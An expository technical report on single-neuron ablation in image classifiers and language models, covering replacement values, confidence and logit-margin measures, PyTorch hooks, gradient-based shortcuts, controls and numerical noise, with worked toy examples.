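# Single-neuron ablation: replacement values, confidence drops and what they say about a neuron's importance

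## Neurons, confidence and the idea of removing one unit

Single-neuron ablation is a way to find out what one unit contributes to a trained neural network. While the network processes an input, a researcher overwrites the unit's value with a constant, usually zero or the unit's average, and leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher then compares the output with that of the intact network. If the network gave its answer a probability of 0.9 before ablation and 0.6 after, the fall of 0.3 serves as a measure of the unit's importance, though it is much harder to interpret than to obtain. The technique works on both image classifiers and language models.

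### What a neuron does

A neuron, or unit, is one number in a layer of a network. To compute it, the network multiplies each of the layer's inputs by an incoming weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs of 2 and 1, incoming weights of 1 and −0.5, and no bias, the sum is 1.5. The common function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is also 1.5. The network then multiplies the activation by outgoing weights. If these are 0.4 and −0.2, the neuron contributes 0.6 to one place and −0.3 to another. A convolutional image network applies the same incoming weights across the image, which produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions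 for Generalization*, count an entire feature map as one unit, and this report does the same.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which holds the neurons. The residual stream connects the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original token embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word or piece of a word) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 numbers per token. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072.

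Because the layer only adds, its output splits neuron by neuron. Leaving out the bias,

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is the list of its outgoing weights. The formula is not special to text: *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) uses it for language models trained on proteins. Ablating neuron i changes exactly one term of this sum. Everything downstream then works from a slightly different stream, so the effect on the final output can be larger or smaller than that one term suggests.

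In recent models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. The model computes a sum with each set, passes the first sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the second. If the first sum is 2, the function Swish turns it into about 1.76, and if the second sum is −3, the activation is about −5.3. Such a neuron can therefore add its output weights to the stream on one input and subtract them on another. Zero lies in the middle of its range, rather than at the bottom as it does for a ReLU neuron.

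### From logits to confidence

After the last block, a language model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). An image classifier produces one logit per class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Confidence is the probability p that the intact network gives to a stated answer, usually the correct one or its own top answer, which has a confidence of about 0.67 in this example.

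Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Halving the original logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 keeps the ranking but lowers the top probability to 0.51, so confidence can change while the answer stays the same.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, replaced final-layer neurons of LLaMA2 7B with their average activations, one at a time, over 4,000 tokens. For a distinct set of these neurons, the replacement changed how spread out the output distribution was but rarely changed the top token. These neurons write mostly to directions of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to almost zero. They still increase the stream's overall spread, and the last normalisation step divides by that spread, which shrinks all the logits together. Counting only changed answers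 would therefore miss most of these neurons' effect.

### Watching a neuron and removing it

Ablation is meant to show what a network would output if one unit carried no information about the input. It therefore replaces the unit's value with a constant, which is the same for every input and so gives later layers no information about it.

An older way to study a unit is to observe what activates it. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, trace this approach to the neuroscience concept of the receptive field, the stimulus that makes a cell respond most. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and machine-learning researchers now synthesise the image that activates an artificial unit most strongly. If a unit is active for cats and quiet otherwise, its activation correlates with cats, but this doesn't show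 whether any later layer uses the activation. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it.

A neuron's outgoing weights are not enough to establish its importance either. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) searched four language models for neurons and similar single directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. It then tested each one by intervening on it while the model judged statements true or false. One or two per model accounted for about half of the effect on the verdict. Some of the others had no effect, and some pushed against the correct verdict, although their weights were just as clearly tied to words for truth and falsity.

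### Lesions, skeletons and clamped units

The idea of removing a part to learn what it does comes from the study of brains. In the nineteenth century the French physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains. Animals without a cerebellum lost their coordination and balance, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts, but his instruments were too crude for precise lesions, and he concluded that cognitive functions are spread across the cerebrum. The best-known human case is the patient H.M., whose ability to form new memories was severely impaired after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. Brenda Milner and her colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming new memories. Such evidence indicates that a part is necessary for a function, which a statistical association cannot show, and *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural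 network* credits lesion studies with a lasting authority on questions of cause for this reason.

Franz Joseph Gall, the anatomist who held that different faculties are located in different parts of the brain, was an early critic of ablation. He asked how anyone could know that its effects stop at the edge of the removed area. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, he also denied that the loss of a function shows that the removed part alone is responsible for it. Nobody controls the state of a patient's brain before the damage, so *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* classes the method as only quasi-experimental.

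An artificial network removes two of these difficulties. The experimenter can silence exactly one unit, run the same input with and without it, and restore it afterwards. In a living brain, technical limits make it hard to silence a single neuron. Gall's point about sole responsibility still applies to artificial networks.

In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, turned the lesion into a score for artificial units. They defined the relevance of unit i as

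ρᵢ = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i)

with the error taken over the whole training set. If the error is 1 with the unit and 4 without it, the relevance is 3. They gave several reasons why large outgoing weights are a poor substitute. The effects of those weights can cancel. The units they feed may already be near the limit of their range, or may themselves have weak connections onward. And a unit whose activity hardly varies does nothing that a bias could not do.

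In one small experiment, they trained a network on four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. Input A alone was enough to solve the task, but training produced connection strengths of 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which mirror the correlations. Judged by these weights, B would be more than a third as important as A. However, the relevance of A was 5.36, and the relevance of the other three was negligible.

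The drawback was the amount of computation, since each unit needs its own pass through the training data. Testing 1,000 units on 10,000 training examples requires ten million presentations. Mozer and Smolensky therefore attached an imaginary gate α to each unit. At α = 1 the unit operates normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network, which researchers now call zero ablation. Mozer and Smolensky estimated each unit's relevance from the slope of the error at α = 1. A procedure much like ordinary training computes that slope for all units at once.

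Morcos and colleagues ran the experiment on deep image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network and a 50-layer network trained on the large ImageNet dataset. They stressed that they clamped the units' activations to a fixed value and did not change the weights. Morcos and Barrett say in the post *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018) that experimental neuroscience inspired the work. The main finding was that, as they removed more units, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels.

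### Pruning, patching and group ablation

Pruning also removes units, but its purpose is to make the network smaller, so the removal is permanent and retraining often follows. Skeletonization was itself a pruning method that trained a network, scored its units, deleted the least relevant ones and trained it again. On one logic task, networks that began with eight hidden units and shrank to four always found a solution, while networks that had four from the start failed in 17% of runs. Once retraining has adjusted the remaining weights, good performance shows that the network could learn to manage without the unit, but gives little evidence of how much it relied on the unit before.

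Setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every input, but setting its incoming weights to zero leaves the bias in place, so the neuron may still have a constant nonzero activation. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages language models by zeroing weights and, as a check, replaces them with the average weight of the matrix instead. This differs from mean ablation of a neuron, which uses the neuron's average activation over many inputs.

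Activation patching also overwrites an activation, but with the value the same unit takes on a second input chosen for contrast. Ahmad and colleagues paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the attribute asserted. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they gave a single neuron in layer 18 the value it had on the partner statement. The model's preference for the correct verdicts, summed over both statements of a pair, fell from 7.78 to 3.67 logits, a loss of 52.7%. This is a large effect for one neuron, but patching measures something different from ablation. If a unit has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, patching the true statement writes in 1, which is evidence for the wrong answer. A value of 2 would favour neither answer and would presumably do less harm.

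The terminology overlaps. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) calls patching "counterfactual ablation". Resample ablation also takes a value from another input, but it picks that input at random, so the value has no planned relation to the current one.

Many published ablations remove a group of neurons. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), for example, zeroes a set of selected neurons at every token position but the first. Group results need a comparison with random units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that mean ablation of the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon lowers performance by 7.88% on average, against 5.82% for random units, so ablating random units produces most of the drop. A group's drop also can't be divided among its members, because two neurons that supply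 the same information may lower performance only when both are removed.

### What the experimenter has to choose

Every ablation result depends on the replacement value, the score and the set of inputs used for averaging. The replacement value matters because a constant can itself disturb the network. In the image classifiers of Morcos and colleagues, replacing a unit's activation with its mean did more damage than replacing it with zero, though the mean might seem less disruptive.

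The choice of error measure can reverse the ranking of two units by importance. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with two hidden units to turn its output on when inputs A and B are both on or, as an exception, when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule, which by itself gives the right output on 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other learned the exception. With error measured as the absolute distance from the target, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked first. The network learns the exception last, so its remaining error there is larger, and squaring makes that one case dominate.

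The average drop in confidence depends on which inputs are tested. Suppose that removing the exception unit from the same network lowers confidence in the correct answer from 1 to 0 on the one input it handles and changes nothing on the others. The average drop is about 0.06 over all 16 inputs, but zero over a test set that omits that input.

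## How one neuron is ablated, step by step

The following algorithm ablates each neuron of a network in turn and records the drop in confidence.

```
choose inputs x[1] ... x[N] and an answer y[k] for each input
choose a replacement value r[i] for each neuron i    # 0, or its mean

for each input k:
    p[k] = probability of y[k] in the intact network

for each neuron i:
    attach a hook that overwrites activation i with r[i]
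    for each input k:
        p_after[i,k] = probability of y[k]
        drop[i,k]    = p[k] - p_after[i,k]
    remove the hook
```

Confidence must be measured for the same answer, y, in the intact and ablated runs. If y is the network's top answer, it should be the intact network's top answer, even if the ablated network ranks another one first. The intact network should also be able to give the answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He kept a question only if the model answered it and both of its single steps correctly, with a logit margin of at least 1. That left 10 or 11 questions for each of three small language models.

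A hook is a function that the software calls when a module, such as a layer, runs. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook*, a forward hook receives the module's input and output and can return a modified output, which the rest of the network then uses. Changing the input inside this hook doesn't affect the forward pass, because the module has already run. In recent models, a gated neuron's activation usually appears only as the input to the next matrix multiplication. In that case, the researcher needs another kind of PyTorch hook, which runs before the module.

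Attaching a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` restores the network. If the researcher forgets this step, the ablation stays active in every later run, including those meant to use the intact network. A quick way to test the set-up is to overwrite an activation with its own current value, which should leave the output unchanged.

### What exactly to overwrite

Researchers usually overwrite the activation after the nonlinearity. For zero ablation, overwriting the weighted sum before the nonlinearity often gives the same result, because ReLU, GELU and Swish all turn 0 into 0. For mean ablation, the results can differ. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is −3 on one input and 1 on another. Its activations are 0 and 1, so its mean activation is 0.5. Replacing the weighted sum with its mean, −1, would instead give an activation of 0.

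In an image network, ablation can replace either one number or a whole feature map. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) removed whole maps from an ImageNet classifier by setting the bias to minus infinity, which forces the ReLU output to zero everywhere in the image. Overwriting a single cell would test the unit at only one location. In a 14 × 14 map, the other 195 cells would still pass on whatever the unit detects.

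Language models raise the same issue with token positions. An MLP neuron applies the same weights at every position in the text, so it has one activation per token. Yavuz overwrites only the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* overwrites the activation at every position except the first, because the first is an attention sink, a position where attention heads put much of their attention regardless of the text. Changing the activation there could harm the model for reasons unrelated to the neuron under study.

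The result can depend heavily on which token positions are ablated. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) zeroes the output of whole MLP layers in a Gemma-4 model that receives images as well as text, and measures the loss on 80 answers. Zeroing layers 19 to 21 at the image tokens raised the loss from 0.653 to 0.697 and made 49 of the 80 answers less likely. Zeroing the same layers at the text tokens raised it to 1.331 and made all 80 less likely. The experiment ablated whole layers on one task, so it doesn't indicate how large a single neuron's effect would be, but it does show that ablating a component can have little effect at some positions and a large effect at others.

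Ablating a neuron only at the last position misses whatever it did earlier in the text. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) study how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". The model has to register that "key" is singular and carry this information to the end of the phrase, so the researchers look for the responsible neurons at the word "key". Similarly, in "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 before the model reaches the equals sign. If a researcher has no hypothesis about where a neuron acts, overwriting it at all positions is the safer test of whether it matters, though this can't show where it matters.

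### A toy network worked in full

Take a network with two neurons, A and B, that chooses between two answers. Let m be the logit margin, the logit of the correct answer minus that of the other answer, and let

m = A + B − 2

With two answers, softmax reduces to p = 1/(1 + e^−m), where p is the confidence and m is the margin. On input 1, A is 2 and B is 4, so the margin is 4 and the confidence is 0.982. On input 2, A is 2 and B is 0, so the margin is 0 and the confidence is 0.5. If these two inputs also serve as the reference dataset, both neurons have a mean activation of 2.

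Zeroing A on input 1 changes the margin to 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 and the confidence to 0.881, a raw drop of 0.101. The other cases work the same way.

| Condition | m, input 1 | p, input 1 | m, input 2 | p, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A set to 0 | 2 | 0.881 | −2 | 0.119 |
| B set to 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A set to its mean, 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.500 |
| B set to its mean, 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 2 | 0.881 |

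Mean-ablating A changes nothing, because A already has its mean value on both inputs. Mean-ablating B on input 2 raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.881. The algorithm records this as a drop of −0.381, and the minus sign should stay in the results.

### What a full sweep costs

Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Ablating them one at a time takes one extra forward pass per neuron for every batch of inputs. If one pass takes a tenth of a second, one batch takes almost 13 hours and a thousand batches take about 530 days. Computing the means adds little time, since a single run over the reference dataset yields the averages of all neurons.

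Treating each token position separately multiplies the number again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a larger language model.

Ablating a neuron doesn't change the results of earlier layers, so a researcher can store those results from the intact run and start each ablated run at the neuron's layer. This saves about half of the computation on average. If the ablation affects only the last token, the stored results for all earlier tokens remain valid in every layer, because later tokens in these models don't affect earlier ones. A researcher can also batch many copies of one prompt and overwrite a different neuron in each copy, which uses the hardware better but doesn't reduce the number of calculations.

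### The gradient shortcut

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, offers a much cheaper estimate. The gradient ∂p/∂a is the rate at which the confidence p changes when the activation a changes slightly. If the rate stayed constant all the way from a to the replacement value r, the drop would be

p − p′ ≈ (a − r) × ∂p/∂a

For zero ablation, the first-order estimate of the confidence drop is a × ∂p/∂a, where a is the neuron's activation and p is the model's confidence. For mean ablation, it is (a − μ) × ∂p/∂a, where μ is the neuron's mean activation. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all neurons, so two passes replace the 458,752 needed to ablate each neuron separately.

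Mozer and Smolensky's gate uses the same idea. Because the gate multiplies the activation a by α, the derivative of the error with respect to α at α = 1 is a times the gradient of the error with respect to a. Kramár and colleagues study attribution patching, the version in which r is the activation from a second, contrasting prompt. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

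The estimate is exact for the toy network's margin m, because m is a plain sum, but not for the confidence p. The slope of p with respect to either neuron is p(1 − p), which is 0.0177 on input 1 and 0.25 on input 2.

| Ablation | Input | Estimated drop in p | Measured drop in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 0 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.101 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.482 |
| B set to its mean | 1 | 0.035 | 0.101 |
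| A set to 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| B set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B set to its mean | 2 | −0.500 | −0.381 |

On input 1 the network is so confident that small changes in B hardly affect p, and the estimate for zeroing B is almost seven times too small. Using the logit margin as the score avoids this error. But the margin depends on which alternative answer is used, and Kramár and colleagues point out that a specific alternative may mean little when several continuations of a text are plausible.

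### Where the shortcut fails

The same flattening, called saturation, can occur inside the network, where changing the final score doesn't help. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate it with a unit whose activation is 2 and whose only effect passes through a function that levels off at 1. A slight change to the activation has no effect, so the gradient and the estimated importance are both zero. But setting the activation to 0 would remove the entire output.

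Kramár and colleagues identify cancellation as a second source of error. A neuron can affect the output directly, through its own contribution to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it becomes −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that an accidental cancellation is unlikely to appear in all the estimates. On a prompt about cities and countries, this raised the ranks of the most badly underrated neurons in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

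Such failures are more likely the further ablation moves the activation. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons up and down in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They called a neuron linear if, for shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95. About 95% of the sampled neurons in Llama-3.1-8B met this standard, but only 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. Larger shifts weakened the relationship. The shortcut is therefore riskier for a neuron with an activation of 6 than for one with an activation of 0.5, though the more active neuron may also be more interesting.

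In their results, the size of the gradient closely matched the size of the measured slope, with an average correlation of 0.96 across seven models, but the signs often disagreed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the signed correlation was only 0.007. This is puzzling because, for a smooth function and small shifts, the measured slope should match the gradient in both size and sign. The mismatch may come from how the experiment applied the shifts, but it is a good reason to check the direction of an effect by ablation.

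Integrated gradients is one method that tries to correct for saturation. It averages the gradient over a series of steps from a baseline input to the real one, which includes steps where the function is still responsive. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) compared it with the simple shortcut on a classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations had changed most, clamped them to their values on an all-black image, and measured how well each method predicted the effect. The errors were almost identical, although integrated gradients with ten steps took about 40 times as long. They still advise against the shortcut in most cases, because they expect it to do less well where saturation is stronger.

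Relevance patching (RelP) replaces each nonlinearity in the backward pass with a linear approximation that fits the current input, then multiplies activation by gradient as before. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies it to single MLP neurons. On subject–verb agreement tests, about 200 neurons chosen this way accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour, whereas integrated gradients needed more neurons.

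### Shortlisting by gradient, then measuring

Researchers usually rank all neurons by gradient and then ablate only those at the top, because the gradient estimate takes little compute and ablation gives a reliable measurement. Yavuz ranked the neurons of the relevant layers by the estimated change in logit margin and, for his two-step questions, measured the top 300. Yao and colleagues use their RelP scores to form hypotheses and test the highest-ranked neurons by mean ablation. They take the means from 400 pairs of sentences built on the same template as the test sentences, so the means describe the neurons' behaviour on that kind of sentence rather than on text in general.

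Measuring the effect of each shortlisted neuron shows which ones the gradient overestimated, but neurons it underestimated go unmeasured because they aren't on the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues therefore intervene on random subsets of the remaining neurons. They compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given neuron with that of subsets that don't, which lets them put an upper limit on the effect of any neuron left off the shortlist. Their experiments used replacement values from a second prompt, and they only conjecture that the results carry over to zero and mean ablation.

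*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many of the relevant neurons such shortlists include. Earlier work had identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest activation-times-gradient scores on addition prompts included 17 of those 28. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 reference neurons.

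They also compared this score, activation times gradient, with the gradient alone and the activation alone. For each score, they selected the top five neurons per layer on a million prompts, grouped neurons that often appeared together, and counted the test prompts on which at least one group passed their ablation tests. Groups chosen by activation times gradient passed on 9.9% of the prompts, those chosen by gradient alone on 6.3%, and those chosen by activation alone on 2.7%. Groups with randomly shuffled members passed on 2.9%, so choosing neurons by activation alone was no better than shuffling.

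Ablation is a less neutral test of which score best captures importance. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed feature maps one at a time and compared the fall in the top answer's logit with several scores on 100 images. The fall had a correlation of 0.92 with activation times gradient and 0.79 with conductance, their own measure, which applies integrated gradients to hidden units. They argued that this comparison artificially favours the gradient, because removing one unit from an otherwise intact network is nearly the same as computing a gradient with a large step.

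Their other test supports this. They used each score to choose a few feature maps, then trained a small classifier on those maps alone. With five maps, the classifier was correct 69% of the time using maps chosen by conductance and 57% using maps chosen by activation times gradient. The ablation test had ranked the two scores in the opposite order. The high correlation is useful to a researcher who only wants to predict the result of an ablation, but it is weak evidence that either the gradient or the ablation measures importance in any wider sense.

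### Controls and numerical noise

The standard control for a measured drop is to ablate randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in the same way. Using the same layers matters because ablation does much more damage in some layers than in others. In the Gemma-4 experiment, zeroing the MLPs at the image tokens raised the loss by 0.621 in layers 4 to 6 but by only 0.011 in layers 13 to 15. If the random neurons came from a layer where ablation does little damage, almost any neuron from a more sensitive layer would look special by comparison.

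In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons in a small Qwen model lowered the logit margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged. He also zeroed neurons with high activations but low estimated effects, to test whether removing any large activation is enough to disturb the network. These controls are limited, since replacing the selected neurons with their means did almost no harm. Yavuz also drew only one random set per question, so the experiment doesn't show how much the effect varies between random sets. For a single neuron, a more informative control would be to ablate, for example, 100 others from its layer and report where its effect ranks among theirs.

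A control can also come from the same input. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that solves Sudoku puzzles, using 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit left. Mean-ablating the neuron or neurons tied to one cell lowered the logit of its correct digit by 11.4 and the probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell, which general damage to the network would also have lowered, rose by 0.66.

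Rounding may cause part of any small difference. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight binary digits of precision. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, so a logit of 20.05 becomes 20. The rounding errors also depend on the order in which numbers are added, which can change with the number of inputs in a batch, so Yavuz included an unmodified copy of the prompt in every batch and measured each effect against that copy rather than an earlier run.

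To measure the remaining noise, he repeated 30 of the interventions on each question with a different batch size and without stored intermediate results. He used the largest discrepancy as the noise floor, which was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits depending on the model. The effects of single neurons in the capital-city experiment were too small to distinguish reliably from this noise, so he reran that experiment in float32, a more precise 32-bit format. When he tested whether pairs of neurons interact, he required an effect of at least three times the noise floor.

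The same error in logits changes the confidence by different amounts, depending on how high the confidence was to begin with. With two possible answers, an error that lowers the logit difference by 0.5 reduces a confidence of 0.5 to 0.38, but reduces a confidence of 0.982 only to 0.971. A researcher who scores neurons by their confidence drop should therefore measure the noise as a confidence drop too, on the same inputs.

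## The replacement value: zero, mean and the alternatives

To ablate a unit, a researcher has to write some number in place of its activation, and that number can decide whether the unit looks important. Researchers mainly choose among four, each of which simulates a different kind of failure:

- Zero ablation writes in 0, as if the unit never fired.
- Mean ablation writes in the unit's average activation over a reference dataset, as if the unit were stuck at its average level.
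- Resample ablation writes in the activation that the unit takes on another input, drawn at random from the reference dataset, as if the unit had received the wrong input.
- Optimal ablation writes in the constant that changes the network's predictions least on average, as if the unit were stuck at the value that suits the rest of the network best.

None of these values depends on the current input, so later layers get no information about the input from the unit. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this total ablation. Adding random noise to the activation is a partial ablation. If a unit's activation is 0 on some inputs and 6 on others, noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves the two cases easy to tell apart. Activation patching from a paired prompt is also partial, because the partner prompt usually shares most of its words with the original.

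### What each value removes

Suppose that a later part of the network reads the unit linearly. It multiplies the activation a by a fixed weight w and adds the product to a score, such as the logit margin. Replacing a with r then changes the score by w(a − r). If the activation has mean μ and variance σ² (its average squared distance from the mean), the average squared change in the score is

w²[σ² + (μ − r)²]

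This follows from writing a − r as (a − μ) + (μ − r) and squaring it. The cross term contains a − μ, which averages to zero, so only the two squares remain. In resample ablation, r also varies, with the same mean and variance as a, so (μ − r)² averages to σ².

| Replacement value | Average squared change in the score |
|---|---|
| Zero | w²(μ² + σ²) |
| Mean | w²σ² |
| Activation on a random other input | 2w²σ² |

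For a unit with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the three results are 10, 1 and 2 times w².

The variance reflects how the activation differs between inputs, and a linear readout could use only those differences to tell inputs apart. The μ² term comes from a constant offset, which zero ablation also removes. The offset carries no information about the input, but training adjusted the later layers while it was present, so removing it can still disturb them. If a unit's mean is close to 0, as it may be for a gated neuron that takes both signs, zero and mean ablation give nearly the same result.

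The formula also shows that the mean is the constant with the smallest average squared effect, because (μ − r)² is zero when r = μ. Li and Janson use this to justify mean ablation where the rest of the network responds roughly linearly. Resampling removes the same information as mean ablation but has twice the average squared effect, because the values it writes in also vary. Its average squared effect is larger than that of zero ablation when the standard deviation σ is larger than the absolute value of the mean.

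In the toy network, where the margin is A + B − 2, neuron A is 2 on both inputs, and neuron B is 4 on input 1 and 0 on input 2. Zeroing A lowers the margin by 2 on both inputs, while zeroing B lowers it by 4 on input 1 and doesn't change it on input 2. The average loss is 2 for both neurons, so by this score they are equally important. Mean ablation, however, has no effect on A, whose activation is the same on both inputs and so carries no information about which one the network received. Mean-ablating B lowers the margin by 2 on input 1 and raises it by 2 on input 2.

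These two changes cancel, so the average margin loss from mean-ablating B is zero. This happens with every linear readout, because w(a − μ) averages to zero over the reference dataset. A researcher who combines mean ablation with a plain average of margin changes could therefore conclude that B doesn't matter either. Averaging the squared or absolute changes avoids this.

### A neuron that is usually off

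The argument for the mean is weaker for neurons that rarely fire. For example, a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean activation of 0.1. It never takes that value, and its usual value is 0.

| Replacement value | Average squared change in activation | Average absolute change | Share of inputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1% |
| Mean | 0.99 | 0.198 | 100% |
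| Random other input | 1.98 | 0.198 | about 2% |

Mean ablation is still slightly better by the squared measure, but only because squaring shrinks the many errors of 0.1 to 0.01. By the absolute measure, it changes the activation nearly twice as much as zero ablation does. The constant that minimises the average absolute change is the median, which is 0 for this neuron.

Whether an error of 0.1 matters depends on what the activation feeds into. A smooth function's output will hardly change, but a later ReLU neuron just below its threshold could switch on. The risk grows when a researcher ablates many units together. If 1,000 neurons like this one fire independently, about ten are active at a time, each at 10, for a total of about 100. Mean-ablating all of them keeps the total at 100 but spreads it across 1,000 activations of 0.1, a pattern that no input would produce.

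Peak ablation avoids such values by replacing the neuron's activation with its most common value. For the neuron above, this is 0. For a neuron whose activations cluster around 0 on 40% of inputs and around 5 on the other 60%, it is 5, whereas the mean is about 3.

### Zero against mean in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation in convolutional networks that sort small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They removed more and more feature maps, either by setting them to zero or by setting each cell of a map to that cell's average over the training set. Zero ablation did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments. They noted that research on pruning generally used zero too.

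This result contradicts the linear formula, under which the mean can never do more damage than zero. But these networks used ReLU, and after removing many maps the researchers were testing the response to a whole pattern of average activations. Morcos and colleagues warn that clamping a unit to a value it is very unlikely to take would probably harm performance drastically. The mean is such a value for a unit that is usually off. This may explain the result, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It also concerns groups of feature maps, so it doesn't establish which value does less damage when only one unit is ablated.

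Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ran similar experiments on fully connected networks for handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. They followed Morcos and colleagues in using zero, but found that in a few cases the networks were slightly more robust to mean ablation. Some of their networks used ReLU and others used the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 when the weighted sum is 0. Zeroing a sigmoid neuron therefore moves it to the bottom of its range. If its activations average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, zeroing has an average squared effect of 0.29w², compared with 0.04w² for mean ablation. A preference for zero that holds for ReLU units therefore needs testing before it is applied to other kinds of unit.

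### The reference dataset

A description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it names the dataset used to compute the mean. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on every question and 0 on all other text. Its mean over a dataset of questions is 6, so mean ablation changes nothing when the test inputs are questions and preserves the information that the text is a question. Over a dataset that is half questions and half other text, its mean is 3, so mean ablation halves the activation on every question and removes that information.

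The formula w²[σ² + (μ − r)²] also applies here, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the test inputs and r is the mean over the reference dataset. A mean from a different kind of text adds an offset error, just as zero does. A mean over sentences built on the same template as the test input avoids this error, but it keeps whatever those sentences have in common.

The current input can also leak into its own replacement value. If the test input is one of ten reference inputs, the activation that ablation is supposed to remove gets a tenth of the weight in the mean. The replacement value is then only 90% as far from the original activation as the mean of the other nine would be, which reduces the squared effect on a linear readout by 19%. Yavuz made this mistake in his first pilot by averaging over his test questions, then switched to a separate set of prompts.

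Li and Janson encountered a less obvious version of this problem. They averaged each component's activation over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position. The prompts varied in length, and the last position of the longest prompt occurs only in that prompt. The mean at that position is the original activation, so ablation there would do nothing. They avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

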